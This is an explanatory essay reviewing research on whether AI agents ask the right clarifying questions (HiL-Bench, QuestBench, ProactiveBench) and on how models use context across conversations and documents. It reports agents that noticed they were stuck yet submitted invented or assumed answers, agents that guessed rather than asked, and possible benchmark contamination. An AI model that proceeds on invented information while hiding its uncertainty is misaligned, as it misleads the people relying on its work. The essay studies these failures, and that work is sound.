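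The models might have failed because they could not solve the underlying problems. To check, Li and colleagues restored the missing facts and kept only the problems that each model could then solve. Gemini's planning score rose from 47.3% to 53.8%, so it still chose the wrong question for nearly half the planning problems it could solve. Its logic score did not change, because it passed the check on all 1,150 logic problems. The logic result is weaker evidence, though, because a model could often pass that check by luck. The answers were true or false, and the researchers kept a problem if the model solved any one of its completed versions. The planning check was harder to pass by luck because the model had to produce a working plan.

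In another test, models could answer "not sure" when a problem lacked information. This was the correct answer to 41.8% of the planning problems, but GPT-4o gave it only 0.7% of the time, Gemini 1.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.6%. These figures fit both explanations. The models may not have noticed that information was missing, or their training may have made them overconfident, an effect that Li and colleagues note was found in earlier research.

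The ability to detect that information is missing was also largely separate from the ability to identify what is missing. The correlation between the two was only about 0.1 on logic and planning, and below 0.3 on mathematics. An agent that detects a gap in the clean-up request may still ask the manager the wrong question, such as one about date formats.

Li and colleagues ran these tests between June 2024 and March 2025. Models have since improved a great deal at logic and planning, and their scores on this test have probably risen too. But the tests also showed that a model can solve a complete problem without being able to say what is missing from an incomplete one, and that finding does not depend on the exact scores.

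### Asking without seeing the gap

Some models readily ask for help without identifying what they need. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models that accept images as well as text. Most were open models from 2023 to 2025, but the set included OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5.2. Each task showed an image from which the model could not reliably name an object, for instance because blocks were hiding it. The model could guess, give up or ask the user for help, such as moving the blocks. If the request was suitable, the model then saw a better image.

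With a clear image from the start, the models named 79.8% of the objects. When they had to ask for a better view, they succeeded in only 17.5% of cases on average. Larger models were not consistently better. A version of InternVL3 with one billion parameters scored 27.1%, while the version with eight billion scored 12.7%.

To find out why some models asked more than others, De Min and colleagues replaced the useful requests with nonsensical ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch. Of the six models tested, three that had often asked kept choosing requests at a substantial rate, and one of them chose nonsense more often than it had chosen useful requests (49% compared with 37%). The other three, which had seldom asked, chose requests 60% to 90% less often than before. The frequent askers apparently would choose almost any option over giving up. A test that only counted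 questions would have ranked them as the better collaborators.

Hints such as "moving the occluding object might reveal what is behind it" raised average success to only 25.8%. In 16% of cases, the models then kept asking until they ran out of turns. Hints this explicit should have helped more if reluctance had been the main problem.

But a short course of training helped a good deal. De Min and colleagues gave two small models 1 point for a correct answer and either 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for a suitable request. To maximise its score on a single turn, a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the reward for a request. When requests earned 0.5, Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 11.0% to 37.4% while making about one request per task. When they earned as much as correct answers, it made 15 requests per task and rarely answered, the opposite of the problem caused by a grader that gives no points for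 questions. The other model reached 40.7% even with equal rewards. The researchers trained on only two of the seven kinds of task, but the models also improved on the other five. Evidently they had some ability to recognise when they needed help that ordinary training had not brought out. Both still fell far short of the 75% and 81% they achieved with clear images.

### How much each explanation accounts for

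For the older chat models, we can make a rough estimate from Su and Cardie's figures. Suppose a model really recognises some share of the ambiguous questions and flags the rest at the same rate as it wrongly flags clear ones. The share it recognises is then

(H − F) / (1 − F),

where H is the share of ambiguous questions it flags and F the share of clear ones. For GPT-4o this is (0.803 − 0.619) / (1 − 0.619), or about 48%. GPT-4.1 comes out at 49%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 35% and Qwen2.5-14B at only 5%.

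GPT-4o missed about half of the ambiguity and asked about only 1% of what it did recognise. Asking about everything it recognised would have raised its rate of asking from 0.5% to 48%, while recognising all the ambiguity but still asking about only 1% of it would have raised the rate to about 1%. So for the stronger models in the study, failing to ask about ambiguity they had recognised accounts for nearly all of the missing questions. The most plausible cause is training that favours answers, along with the instruction to answer. For Qwen2.5-14B, failure to recognise the ambiguity was the larger obstacle. Noisy labels make the exact percentages unreliable, but they would have to be badly wrong to explain the gap between 48% and 0.5%.

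Models' reluctance to ask explains much less about the quality of their questions. Even when the task was to choose a question, the best models in QuestBench failed about half the time on logic and planning. GPT-4o could not have asked about only the 48%, because it could not tell them apart from its false alarms. On harder problems, inability probably accounts for at least as much of the failure as training does.

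Both problems persisted in the early 2026 models that Trinh and colleagues tested in HiL-Bench. Some agents didn't notice that information was missing, and others registered their uncertainty but still went wrong. Reluctance to ask probably accounts for a smaller share of errors than it did when Su and Cardie's models came out, because developers have given their products question tools and some chatbots now ask without prompting. As reluctance declines, more of the remaining errors will come from poor judgment about what to ask. A developer who changed only the reward would probably give the sales manager an agent that asks her more questions, including quite a few unnecessary ones.

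## Whether models can be trained to ask at the right moment

Training an agent to ask better questions, not just more of them, requires tasks that leave out needed information and a score that falls with each unnecessary question. Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and tests, released such a benchmark, HiL-Bench, in April 2026. At first, the best model completed about a quarter of the tasks. By October, the best score was about 80%. Scale's researchers also used the benchmark to train a smaller model, which learned to ask better questions.

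### How HiL-Bench hides information

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half in programming and half in database work. The programming tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of problems that people reported in real software projects. The database tasks come from a benchmark called BIRD and require the agent to turn a question in plain English into a working query. Elfeki and colleagues chose tasks that leading models could complete about 85% of the time within three attempts when nothing was missing, so that most failures on the altered versions would come from the missing information.

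Annotators then put three to five blockers into each task, for a total of 1,131 blockers. About 42% are missing facts, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a reference to countries in the Middle East, which people would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as asking for figures on northern California schools but naming schools in southern California. The sales manager would create a contradiction if she told the agent to keep everyone who had ordered since 2020 and to delete everyone who had not ordered since 2022.

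An agent usually discovers the blockers only as it works. For example, it may have to open a table to learn that seven rating columns have similar labels and that nothing shows which one holds the overall rating. Contradictions are easier to spot in advance, because the request often contains both conflicting statements.

To stop agents from guessing the answers, the researchers barred annotators from hiding values that an experienced programmer would try first, such as three retries or port 8080, but let them hide an exact colour code or a timeout in milliseconds. The answer could not appear in the code, the database or the tests, and the answer to one blocker could not reveal another. The researchers also compressed each software project's history into a single entry, so that agents could not look up how people had solved the problem. Reviewers checked every task five or six times. The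 researchers kept a task only if models succeeded at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model succeeded close to 90% of the time with all the answers.

The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, which is another language model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. This model compares each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". According to Trinh and colleagues, every agent runs in the same harness, SWE-Agent, and is told that a knowledgeable colleague is available and that it should ask when it cannot find something out for itself. HiL-Bench therefore measures how well an agent asks when told to, which is easier than asking well by default.

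### How Ask-F1 scores questions

Ask-F1 combines two shares. Precision, P, is the share of the agent's questions that hit a blocker, and recall, R, is the share of the blockers that it asks about. The score is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the manager's request contains four blockers: which copy of the database to use, what "clean up" covers, what to do about unpaid invoices, and how long a customer must have been inactive to count as old. The agent asks five questions. Three of them hit different blockers, and the other two are about date formats. Precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4, so

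Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67.

The harmonic mean is low if either share is low. An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of a task's five blockers has a recall of 80% but an Ask-F1 of 0.15. An agent that asks one good question about the manager's request and then starts work has a precision of 100% but an Ask-F1 of 0.4.

When each useful question hits a different blocker, the formula simplifies to

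Ask-F1 = 2 × hits / (questions + blockers).

One more question therefore raises the expected score if its chance of finding a new blocker is greater than half the current Ask-F1. The agent in the example should ask again if it estimates that chance at more than one in three. This threshold is the same whether the question is about permanent deletions or column headings, whereas under the value-of-information rule it would depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The difference matters little in HiL-Bench, where every blocker is serious enough to ruin the task, but it would matter much more in office work.

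Ask-F1 also doesn't account for when the agent asks, so a question just before it submits its work counts as much as one at the start. In HiL-Bench, the agent can still use a late answer, because it only has to submit a query or a code change and can rewrite either. On the live customer database, an agent that asks late might already have made the deletion.

An agent with a good Ask-F1 can still fail the task. For example, an agent that resolves only three of four blockers fails, because the tasks require every answer. The researchers therefore also report pass@3, the share of tasks that the agent completes in at least one of three independent runs.

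### How the April models failed

The table gives the results for the four models that Elfeki and colleagues tested. The two "completed" columns show pass@3.

| Model | Type of task | Completed with all information | Completed when it had to ask | Blockers found (recall) | Questions that hit (precision) | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
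| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
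| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

*HiL-Bench*, a summary by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) for Scale's website, gives best results of 38% on databases and 12% on programming, as does the text of the paper. These differ slightly from the figures in the table, which match the leaderboard.

Completion rates are lower than the rates at which agents find blockers, because an agent has to find every blocker in the same run. Suppose an agent finds each of four blockers 61% of the time, independently of the others. It finds all four in 0.61^4, or about 14%, of its runs. Given three runs per task, it finds all four at least once on about 36% of tasks. Opus 4.6 completed 39% of the database tasks. For programming, where it found 35% of the blockers, the same calculation gives about 4%. The actual figure was 9%, perhaps partly because programming tasks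 have slightly fewer blockers. A moderate improvement in finding blockers can therefore greatly raise the completion rate.

The models failed in different ways. OpenAI's two models asked fewer than two questions per task, although a task has nearly four blockers on average. More than half of their questions were useful, so they evidently asked too few. When a request mentioned mentorship badges, for instance, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. In another task, GPT-5.4 based its answer on a column called economic_resilience even though, according to the documentation, that column did not exist in the live database.

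Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem on databases. It found almost as many blockers as Opus 4.6 but needed 6.6 questions per task, compared with 4.5 for Opus, because many of its questions were too broad for the tool to accept. If each question took five minutes of the manager's time, she would spend 33 minutes per task answering Gemini and about 22 answering Opus. Earlier models differed in the same way in the LHAW tests.

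Access to the question tool also changed how Gemini failed. Among failed database runs caused by errors in tool use, the share in which Gemini never took the decisive step fell from 56% without the question tool to 18% with it, while the share in which it took the step wrongly rose from 38% to 82%. The change is large, but the exact percentages mean little because there were only 17 such failures with the question tool.

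Claude Opus 4.6 explored much longer than the other models, using up to five times as many tokens. According to the summary on Scale's website, in 45% of its "alignment failures", meaning runs in which it pursued the wrong goal or invented information, it recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That figure comes from nine of 20 failed database runs in which the agent could not have asked, because it had no question tool. With the tool, the figure was eight of 20, which is better evidence that Opus sometimes noticed a problem and still did not ask about it.

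Opus asked 4.7 questions per programming task, more than the average number of blockers, so reluctance to ask can't have been its main problem there. Only about one in four of those questions addressed a blocker. Elfeki and colleagues think programming is harder because models know so much about common engineering practice that a default choice seems good enough, even when the project needs something else. A database question about "overcrowded" schools has no such default, so the missing information is easier to recognise.

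A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, sorted the more than 3,600 failed runs into types. It nearly always gave the same labels when it repeated the exercise, though consistent labels can still be wrong. The researchers also checked random samples by hand. The counts of questions and blockers do not depend on this sorting and show the same differences between the models.

### From 24% to 80% in six months

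Opus 4.6 led the first leaderboard, completing 24.3% of tasks. By June its successor, Opus 4.7, had reached 27.7%, but this gain was smaller than the margins of error, which were more than five points. In October Scale Labs, the company's research arm, listed three models with much higher scores: Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 (79.7%), Meta's MuseSpark 1.3 (66.9%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (65.3%).

These scores are comparable only if Scale still measured the same thing in the same way. Its October overview names neither the metric nor the harness. The metric still seems to be the share of tasks completed. Muse Wonder's 79.67% is 239 out of 300, just as Opus 4.7's 27.67% was 83 out of 300, and the printed margin of error fits the same calculation. An average such as Ask-F1 would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But the scores don't show how many attempts the models had, or whether Scale changed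 the harness, the step limit or the instructions. A better harness alone could account for part of the rise.

If the metric is still pass@3, the sales manager should expect a success rate below 80%, because she will run the job once. An agent that completes 80% of tasks in at least one of three runs will complete, on average, between 41% and 80% of them in a single run. The average is 41% if all tasks are equally hard for the agent, and 80% if it always succeeds at some tasks and never at the rest.

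Agents have also improved less at asking than their scores suggest. If each task has the average 3.8 blockers, and an agent finds each one independently and makes no other mistakes, it has to find about 53% of them to score 24%, and about 79% to score 80%. That would still be a large improvement in half a year, with the best agents now missing about one blocker in five, down from about half.

Better programming explains little of the improvement, so most of it must have come from better questions or from some way of getting the answers without asking. When given all the information, Opus 4.6 already completed 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the programming tasks. If it had asked the same questions but made no technical mistakes, its scores with information missing would have risen to roughly 43% and 14%, or about 28% overall.

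One such way is training on the benchmark itself. Anyone can download 200 of the 300 tasks, and Scale keeps the other 100 private. But even if Muse Wonder had memorised and completed all 200 public tasks, it would still have needed 39 of the private ones to reach 239. That 39% would be higher than any model's overall score in June. GPT-6 Astra's total is low enough that it could in theory have come entirely from the public tasks, though there is no particular reason to think it did. Scale could settle the matter by publishing separate scores for the private tasks.

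Developers may also have trained their models on similar tasks. The benchmark's code and harness are public, and the model behind the question tool is open, so any company can build such tasks and let its agents practise against the same simulated colleague. This is a legitimate way to train, and the optimists recommend it, but it might improve HiL-Bench scores far more than it improves the questions a manager receives. According to The Indian Express' *What is the ‘Muse Wonder’ model*, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI unit, wrote in a post that the unit's research process starts with evaluations and that it built an internal index of what makes a model useful as a personal agent. So Meta evidently trained with this kind of use in mind, although the post does not mention HiL-Bench.

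The companies themselves claim a general improvement. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) that the models keep working when a task gets hard, ask for clarification when needed and check in before doing anything important. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. In OpenAI's coding product, Codex, the model can continue with work that does not depend on the answer, and if the user does not reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate. The behavior both companies describe is what the manager needs, but neither backs its claims with a measurement of how often its model asks the right question in ordinary use.

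Meta has close ties to Scale AI, which runs the test. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in June 2025 and made Wang, Scale's co-founder, its chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. Wang still led Meta's AI work when it released Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026. There is no evidence that Meta saw the private tasks, but an outsider cannot rule it out.

Scale's rule against repeated exposure allows a model on its leaderboards only the first time its maker encounters the prompts. Yet two Meta models are in the top three, and two Claude models were on the June list. Either Scale applies the rule in a way that allows several models from one company, or the makers of the later models had already seen the prompts.

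GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that Meta's connection with Scale doesn't explain the whole improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 9.3% in June and belonged to the family that asked least. GPT-6 Astra's rise to 65% suggests that OpenAI changed how its models ask, even if part of the gain comes from practice on similar tasks. Targeted training of this kind is probably the main reason for the rise at both companies, because scores had hardly moved between April and June, and general progress alone probably would not have raised them so far.

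### Training a model with a reward for questions

Elfeki and colleagues published a training experiment along with the benchmark. They found Ask-F1 hard to use directly as a reward, since it gives the model a single number at the end of a long task. They replaced it with rewards that arrive along the way:

- +0.3 for each question that hits a blocker
- −0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one already answered
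- at the end, the share of blockers that the agent asked about, between 0 and 1

In the manager's example with four blockers, the agent that asks five questions and finds three blockers scores 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45. A perfect set of four questions scores 2.2. An agent that asks 50 questions to find all four blockers scores −2.4, so the scoring discourages asking too many questions.

The reward is generous to uncertain questions. If a question has a probability p of hitting a new blocker in a task with four, its expected reward is

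p × (0.3 + 0.25) − (1 − p) × 0.1 = 0.65p − 0.1,

which is positive whenever p is above about 15%. A model in training therefore gains by asking even if five of its six questions miss. The researchers chose unequal rewards deliberately, to encourage the model to try out questions. But an agent trained this way may ask more than a busy manager would like, and a developer would probably want a larger penalty in a finished product.

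An agent that never asks gets a reward of 0, which is more than it would get for questions that nearly always miss. A model that starts out very bad at asking could therefore learn to stay silent. Elfeki and colleagues meant to prevent this by withholding the final reward unless the agent finds at least one blocker, but the rule has no effect because the share of blockers found is already 0 when the agent finds none. The low threshold protects the model instead, as long as about one in six of its questions can find a blocker from the start.

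The researchers applied this reward to Qwen3 32B, an open model, using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then tested them on 30 other tasks of each type. Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on databases and 17 on programming. The models also completed more tasks, even though the reward did not depend on completing them. This supports the researchers' view that poor questions were limiting the model's performance.

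Each version also improved on the type of task it had not practised, though by less. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone, rather than rules specific to databases or programming. This would be important if true, because nobody can build practice tasks for every kind of office work, and the optimists' case depends on models having a general habit of noticing missing information.

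But the two types of task share a question tool, a harness and rules for what counts as a blocker. The tool rejects broad questions and answers narrow ones, so a model could raise its precision by learning to ask about one exact value at a time. That habit would carry over from databases to programming even if the model were no better at noticing what is missing. Higher recall is harder to explain this way, although a model would also look for more blockers if it had learned that every task contains several. With 30 test tasks of each type, one task changes the completion rate by more than three points, so small differences may not be meaningful.

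A stronger test would change the simulated user as well as the subject. Researchers could train a model on HiL-Bench and then give it office tasks with a different simulated user, one who accepts broad questions, sometimes misunderstands them and does not always know the answer. If the model still asked better questions than it did before training, it would be much more plausible that it had learned to recognise what it does not know.

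### Other ways to reward a question

The HiL-Bench reward needs a list of blockers with their answers. Elfeki and colleagues describe the reward as verifiable without human annotation, which is true of the scoring but not of writing the tasks. People had to write the 1,131 blockers, and others had to review them repeatedly. Language models could write more of the tasks, but they might leave out the kinds of information they tend to overlook.

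*When and What to Ask* directly penalizes an agent for going ahead with a gap still open, whereas under the HiL-Bench reward the agent only misses out on points for the blockers it did not find. Zhang, Knox and Choi's method judges a question by the later conversation, which is closer to what a user cares about. However, the developer has to simulate the rest of the conversation for each possible question, and this takes a lot of computation when the task lasts hours.

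A developer could also reward the information that the agent gains. Suppose that before a question the agent gives the manager's actual meaning a probability of p_before, and after her answer p_after. The reward could be

gain = log₂(p_after / p_before).

If the agent thinks she is equally likely to mean merging duplicates or deleting old customers, and her answer settles which, the gain is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. This method needs no list of gaps, only the correct meaning and a way to measure the agent's probabilities. But a question that settles an even choice between two date formats also earns 1 bit. To make the first question worth more, the developer would have to account for the harm a mistake would do, and a wrong estimate of that harm would again train the agent to ask in the wrong places.

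All these rewards can teach an agent to ask about information the developer has counted as missing. HiL-Bench uses annotators to identify that information, Zhang and colleagues' method uses a simulated conversation, and a reward based on information uses the agent's own probabilities. An agent that is confidently wrong about what "clean up" means would expect to gain nothing from asking, so it would seldom ask during training and seldom earn the reward for it. GPT-5.4's errors on HiL-Bench were often of this kind.

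### What a simulated user leaves out

This kind of training takes thousands of conversations, more than any company can ask its customers to sit through. Simulated users make it practical, and they give every model the same answers, so researchers can compare models fairly. But an agent adapts to whoever answers its questions in training, and the simulated colleague in HiL-Bench differs from a sales manager in several ways.

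The tool only recognises the questions on its list. If the agent asks whether there is a backup before it deletes anything, and the annotators did not register this as a blocker, the tool returns "irrelevant question" and the agent's precision falls, even though the question would be excellent in an office. The tool also misses some questions that are on the list. In a check against human labels, it accepted 91% of the relevant questions, and 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant. Elfeki and colleagues consider rejecting a valid question worse than accepting an irrelevant one. They added new phrasings to tasks where the tool often rejected valid questions, but this remained the more common mistake.

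The tool also discourages questions that would save a person time. It treats an overly broad question as irrelevant, and if a question covers two blockers, it answers only one. If an agent asks a manager "What would a clean database look like to you?", she might explain in two minutes that she wants duplicates merged, old customers kept and unpaid invoices left alone. An agent trained against the tool would learn to ask her three separate questions instead. Separate questions are easier to score, but they interrupt her more often.

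Every blocker in HiL-Bench has one exact answer, which the simulated colleague always knows, so that a program can check the result. This leaves out a manager who has forgotten the answer or not yet decided on one. It also doesn't prepare the agent for a manager who answers "whatever you think is best", when the agent would have to judge whether she had really delegated the decision or was just busy.

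The simulated colleague also answers immediately, so the agent has no reason to save questions for a convenient time or decide which parts of the job can continue without a reply. OpenAI says Astra continues with other work in Codex while it waits, but HiL-Bench does not test this.

Finally, every HiL-Bench task contains at least three blockers that the agent cannot guess, so the right number of questions is never zero, and an agent could do well by assuming that something important is always missing. Real requests are often complete, or have only gaps that LHAW calls benign, which an agent can fill in without harm. Researchers could check for this fairly easily by giving a trained agent the original, complete tasks with the question tool still switched on and counting how often it asks. If Muse Wonder asked four questions on complete and altered tasks alike, the manager would soon start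 to answer them without reading them. If it asked almost nothing on the complete tasks and still found four in five blockers on the altered ones, it would have learned much of what she needs.

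## What tests of context show about understanding

After an agent asks the sales manager a good question, it still has to use her answer and everything else it can find out about the job. Researchers test four parts of this ability: keeping track of a conversation, inferring what people mean but leave unsaid, learning new rules from documents, and working out the aim of a situation that nobody has explained. In autumn 2026, the best model scored about 82% on a leading test of conversation, while the best published scores for learning new rules were below 30%. Most of those rule-learning scores came from older models.

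A model can score well for reasons that don't help the manager. It may have met the test items during training, react to a familiar phrase instead of the situation described, or do well only in the format of the test. Researchers can check for memorisation by keeping items secret or by withholding the context and seeing whether the model can still answer. They can also change a detail that changes the right answer, and look for the same skill in a different setting. If a model passes these checks, the manager has good reason to rely on its use of context, whether or not it counts as "real" understanding.

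### Keeping track of a conversation

People rarely put everything into their first message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tests how models cope with this by splitting complete instructions from existing tests into small pieces. A second language model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn. In one of the original problems, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then supplies the numbers one at a time.

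Suppose a model has been given the information that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but not yet that two melt every 15 minutes. If it answers now, its answer will be three hours. But eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The calculation is easy for a model that waits for the last piece of information, but a model that has already answered has to detect that its answer no longer holds.

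The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 instructions for six kinds of task, such as programming, database queries and summaries. They ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse when the instructions came one piece at a time, and scores fell by 39% on average. (The paper also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative drop of only 28%, but its detailed results match the larger figure.) Models that received all the pieces at once, as a list, kept 95% of their original scores, so the new wording did not cause the drop.

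Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times and compared each model's good runs with its bad ones. The 90th percentile of scores, which they call aptitude, fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but users could not rely on them to do it. Minimizing the randomness in the models' word choice barely helped, because one different word early on can change the rest of the conversation.

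An additional experiment most clearly shows why early guesses persist. For four of the tasks, the researchers restated everything the user had said, either at every turn or once at the end.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Complete, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
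| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with the whole list repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when it was given the whole list at the end of the conversation than when it was given the same list in a fresh conversation. It had all the facts in both cases, but in the first its context window also held the earlier conversation, including its own wrong answers and the assumptions it had made to produce them. Laban and Hayashi think models confuse these assumptions with things the user said.

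Other results fit this explanation. In programming and mathematics, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Early guessers did worse despite getting more attempts, since the conversation continues until the model is right or the user has nothing left to add. Models may also guess earlier on harder problems, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Models also tend to patch an old answer instead of starting again. Even correct programs were 27% longer when the instructions arrived in pieces.

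The models also made less use of the middle of the conversation. When they summarised documents that the user had supplied over eight turns, about 20% of their citations went to documents from the last turn and 8% to those from the second or third. If the sales manager mentions unpaid invoices in passing between her first request and her latest correction, that is where the model is most likely to overlook them. Laban and Hayashi advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to list everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with that list.

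Unlike many real people, the simulated users always supplied all the information in the end and never misunderstood a question or gave up, so the researchers expect models to do worse with real users. On the other hand, the simulated users gave out information unusually slowly. To check whether this mattered, the researchers tested two models with the information split into anywhere from one to eight pieces, and both became much less reliable as soon as there were two. In translation, however, where each new batch of sentences left the earlier translations valid, the two models tested did about as well as when they received the whole document at once.

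The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Wizwand's *Multi-turn conversation performance on Average*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a similar comparison from February 2026. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 94.7 with complete instructions and 60.8 with instructions in pieces, a fall of 36%. These figures are second-hand, but the comparison also includes GPT-4o-mini, whose scores of 86.9 and 53.6 are close to those in the original study. The problem therefore seems to have persisted in models that reason at length before they answer, at least as of early 2026.

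The newest results come from Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge*, another test of conversation, which checks whether a model keeps to what the user said earlier. In one example, the user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes, and the model has to leave out nuts without a reminder. The benchmark also tests whether models keep following an instruction from the first turn, revise a text correctly over several rounds, and stay consistent instead of agreeing with whatever the user says. For every conversation, people wrote one yes-or-no question about the final reply, such as whether any of the recipes contains nuts. A language model that judged replies with these questions agreed with experienced raters 93% of the time, compared with 36% without them.

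Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the first results with 41.4%, according to the announcement of the original paper, *MultiChallenge*. By October 2026, Scale Labs listed GPT-6.1 Sol at 82.0%, Gemini 4 Argon at 78.7% and Muse Spark at 75.5%. The margins of error overlap, so these three may be equally good.

This large rise somewhat overstates the progress. The researchers had kept only conversations that at least three of six leading models from 2024 failed, which made the first scores low by design. A new model with different weaknesses would have scored higher even if it was no better overall. Scale Labs also changed the judge and revised 54 tasks in February 2026, so older and newer scores are not strictly comparable. Even so, the leading models' scores rose about 16 points after that revision. In March, Gupta and Siegel (2026) wondered in *MultiChallenge Update* whether the best score at the time,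 65.7%, was close to a ceiling for current methods, but it was not.

Gupta and Siegel also found that models were much worse at revising a text over several rounds (best score 57.5%) than at remembering facts about the user (82.0%). Laban and Hayashi's finding that models hold on to their own earlier drafts could explain this weakness. The October total doesn't show whether models still have it. If the four skills counted equally, a model could score 82% overall with perfect marks on three of them and only 28% on revision.

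### Inferring what people leave unsaid

To understand an unstated meaning, an agent often has to work out what someone else believes. Suppose the sales manager swaps the names of the two database copies while the accountant is on holiday. When the accountant returns, she asks the agent to correct an address "in the live copy". She probably means the copy that had that name before she left. An agent that tracks only the database's current state will change the wrong copy, while one that also tracks what the accountant knows will at least ask her which copy she means.

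Psychologists test this ability in children with false-belief stories. In one version, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to predict what that person thinks is inside. To test language models, the psychologist Michal Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new stories by hand, so that the models could not have memorised them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old would.

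New stories rule out memorised answers, but a model may still have learned a pattern, such as that characters in these stories believe the label. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman made the popcorn bag transparent, so that the person could see what was in it. GPT-3.5 solved the original story and many others like it, but it often failed when a small change of this kind removed the false belief. The model has only read about transparent bags, so it may have trouble with transparency rather than with beliefs, but that could hardly explain all of the many failures Ullman found.

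Researchers can guard against this by scoring stories in pairs. Suppose a test has 50 original stories and 50 altered ones, and a model always answers that people believe the label. It scores 100% on the originals, 0% on the altered stories and 50% overall, which looks like partial ability. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, the model scores 0%. A model that guesses at random between two answers gets 25% of the pairs right on average.

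The best-documented failures on altered stories are now old. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that many openly available models fail when researchers change the stories in trivial ways, and warns that structured tests may make the models' social reasoning look more robust than it is. A test called ExploreToM goes further, using software to search for stories that are as hard as possible for models to follow. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both released in 2024, scored slightly above chance on it, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Because the software looks for a model's weak points, these scores do not show how the models would do on stories that people actually tell.

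Newer models do better on the simple stories, though it is less clear why. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) finds that leading models now often pass the short ones but still do worse than people on harder tests. To find out what makes those tests hard, the paper introduces a tool that translates each story into a formal list of events, with the conditions and effects of every action, and then tracks where everything is. Models' scores rose substantially with this help, which suggests that reasoning about beliefs was not their main difficulty.

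This result makes both low and high scores harder to interpret. A model that fails a difficult belief test may have only lost track of who left the room, and one that passes may have done little more than keep track of such events. Whether the model can do more than that hardly matters for the accountant's request, because the agent only needs to know that she was away when the names changed. It would matter if the agent had to guess why a customer sounds offended, because a list of events wouldn't contain the answer.

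Some evidence also suggests that the ability grows with model size. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that in a 2026 study of 41 open models from five families by Trott and colleagues, larger models responded more to what a story implies about a character's knowledge. However, the statistics of language did not fully explain the same sensitivity in people. This leaves open the possibility that people use something models cannot get from text alone, but it doesn't show what that is.

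### Learning new rules from documents

The company's data policy is a typical case of the third ability. The agent has the document and must apply it, even where it conflicts with what other companies do. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks, which experts wrote so that the answers depend on unfamiliar knowledge. Some sets describe the legal system of an invented country or the grammar of an invented programming language. Others change real facts, so a model relying on its training gets them wrong. An expert needed about 20 hours to prepare each set and its tasks.

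In one task, the model gets the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. The user wants a hazardous load flown out urgently in gusting wind and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that isn't in the manual. The model should refuse to use that command and write a safe procedure using the manual's commands. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, but its procedure left out the request for airspace clearance that the manual requires and didn't fill in which drone should fly or where. It met two of the four criteria.

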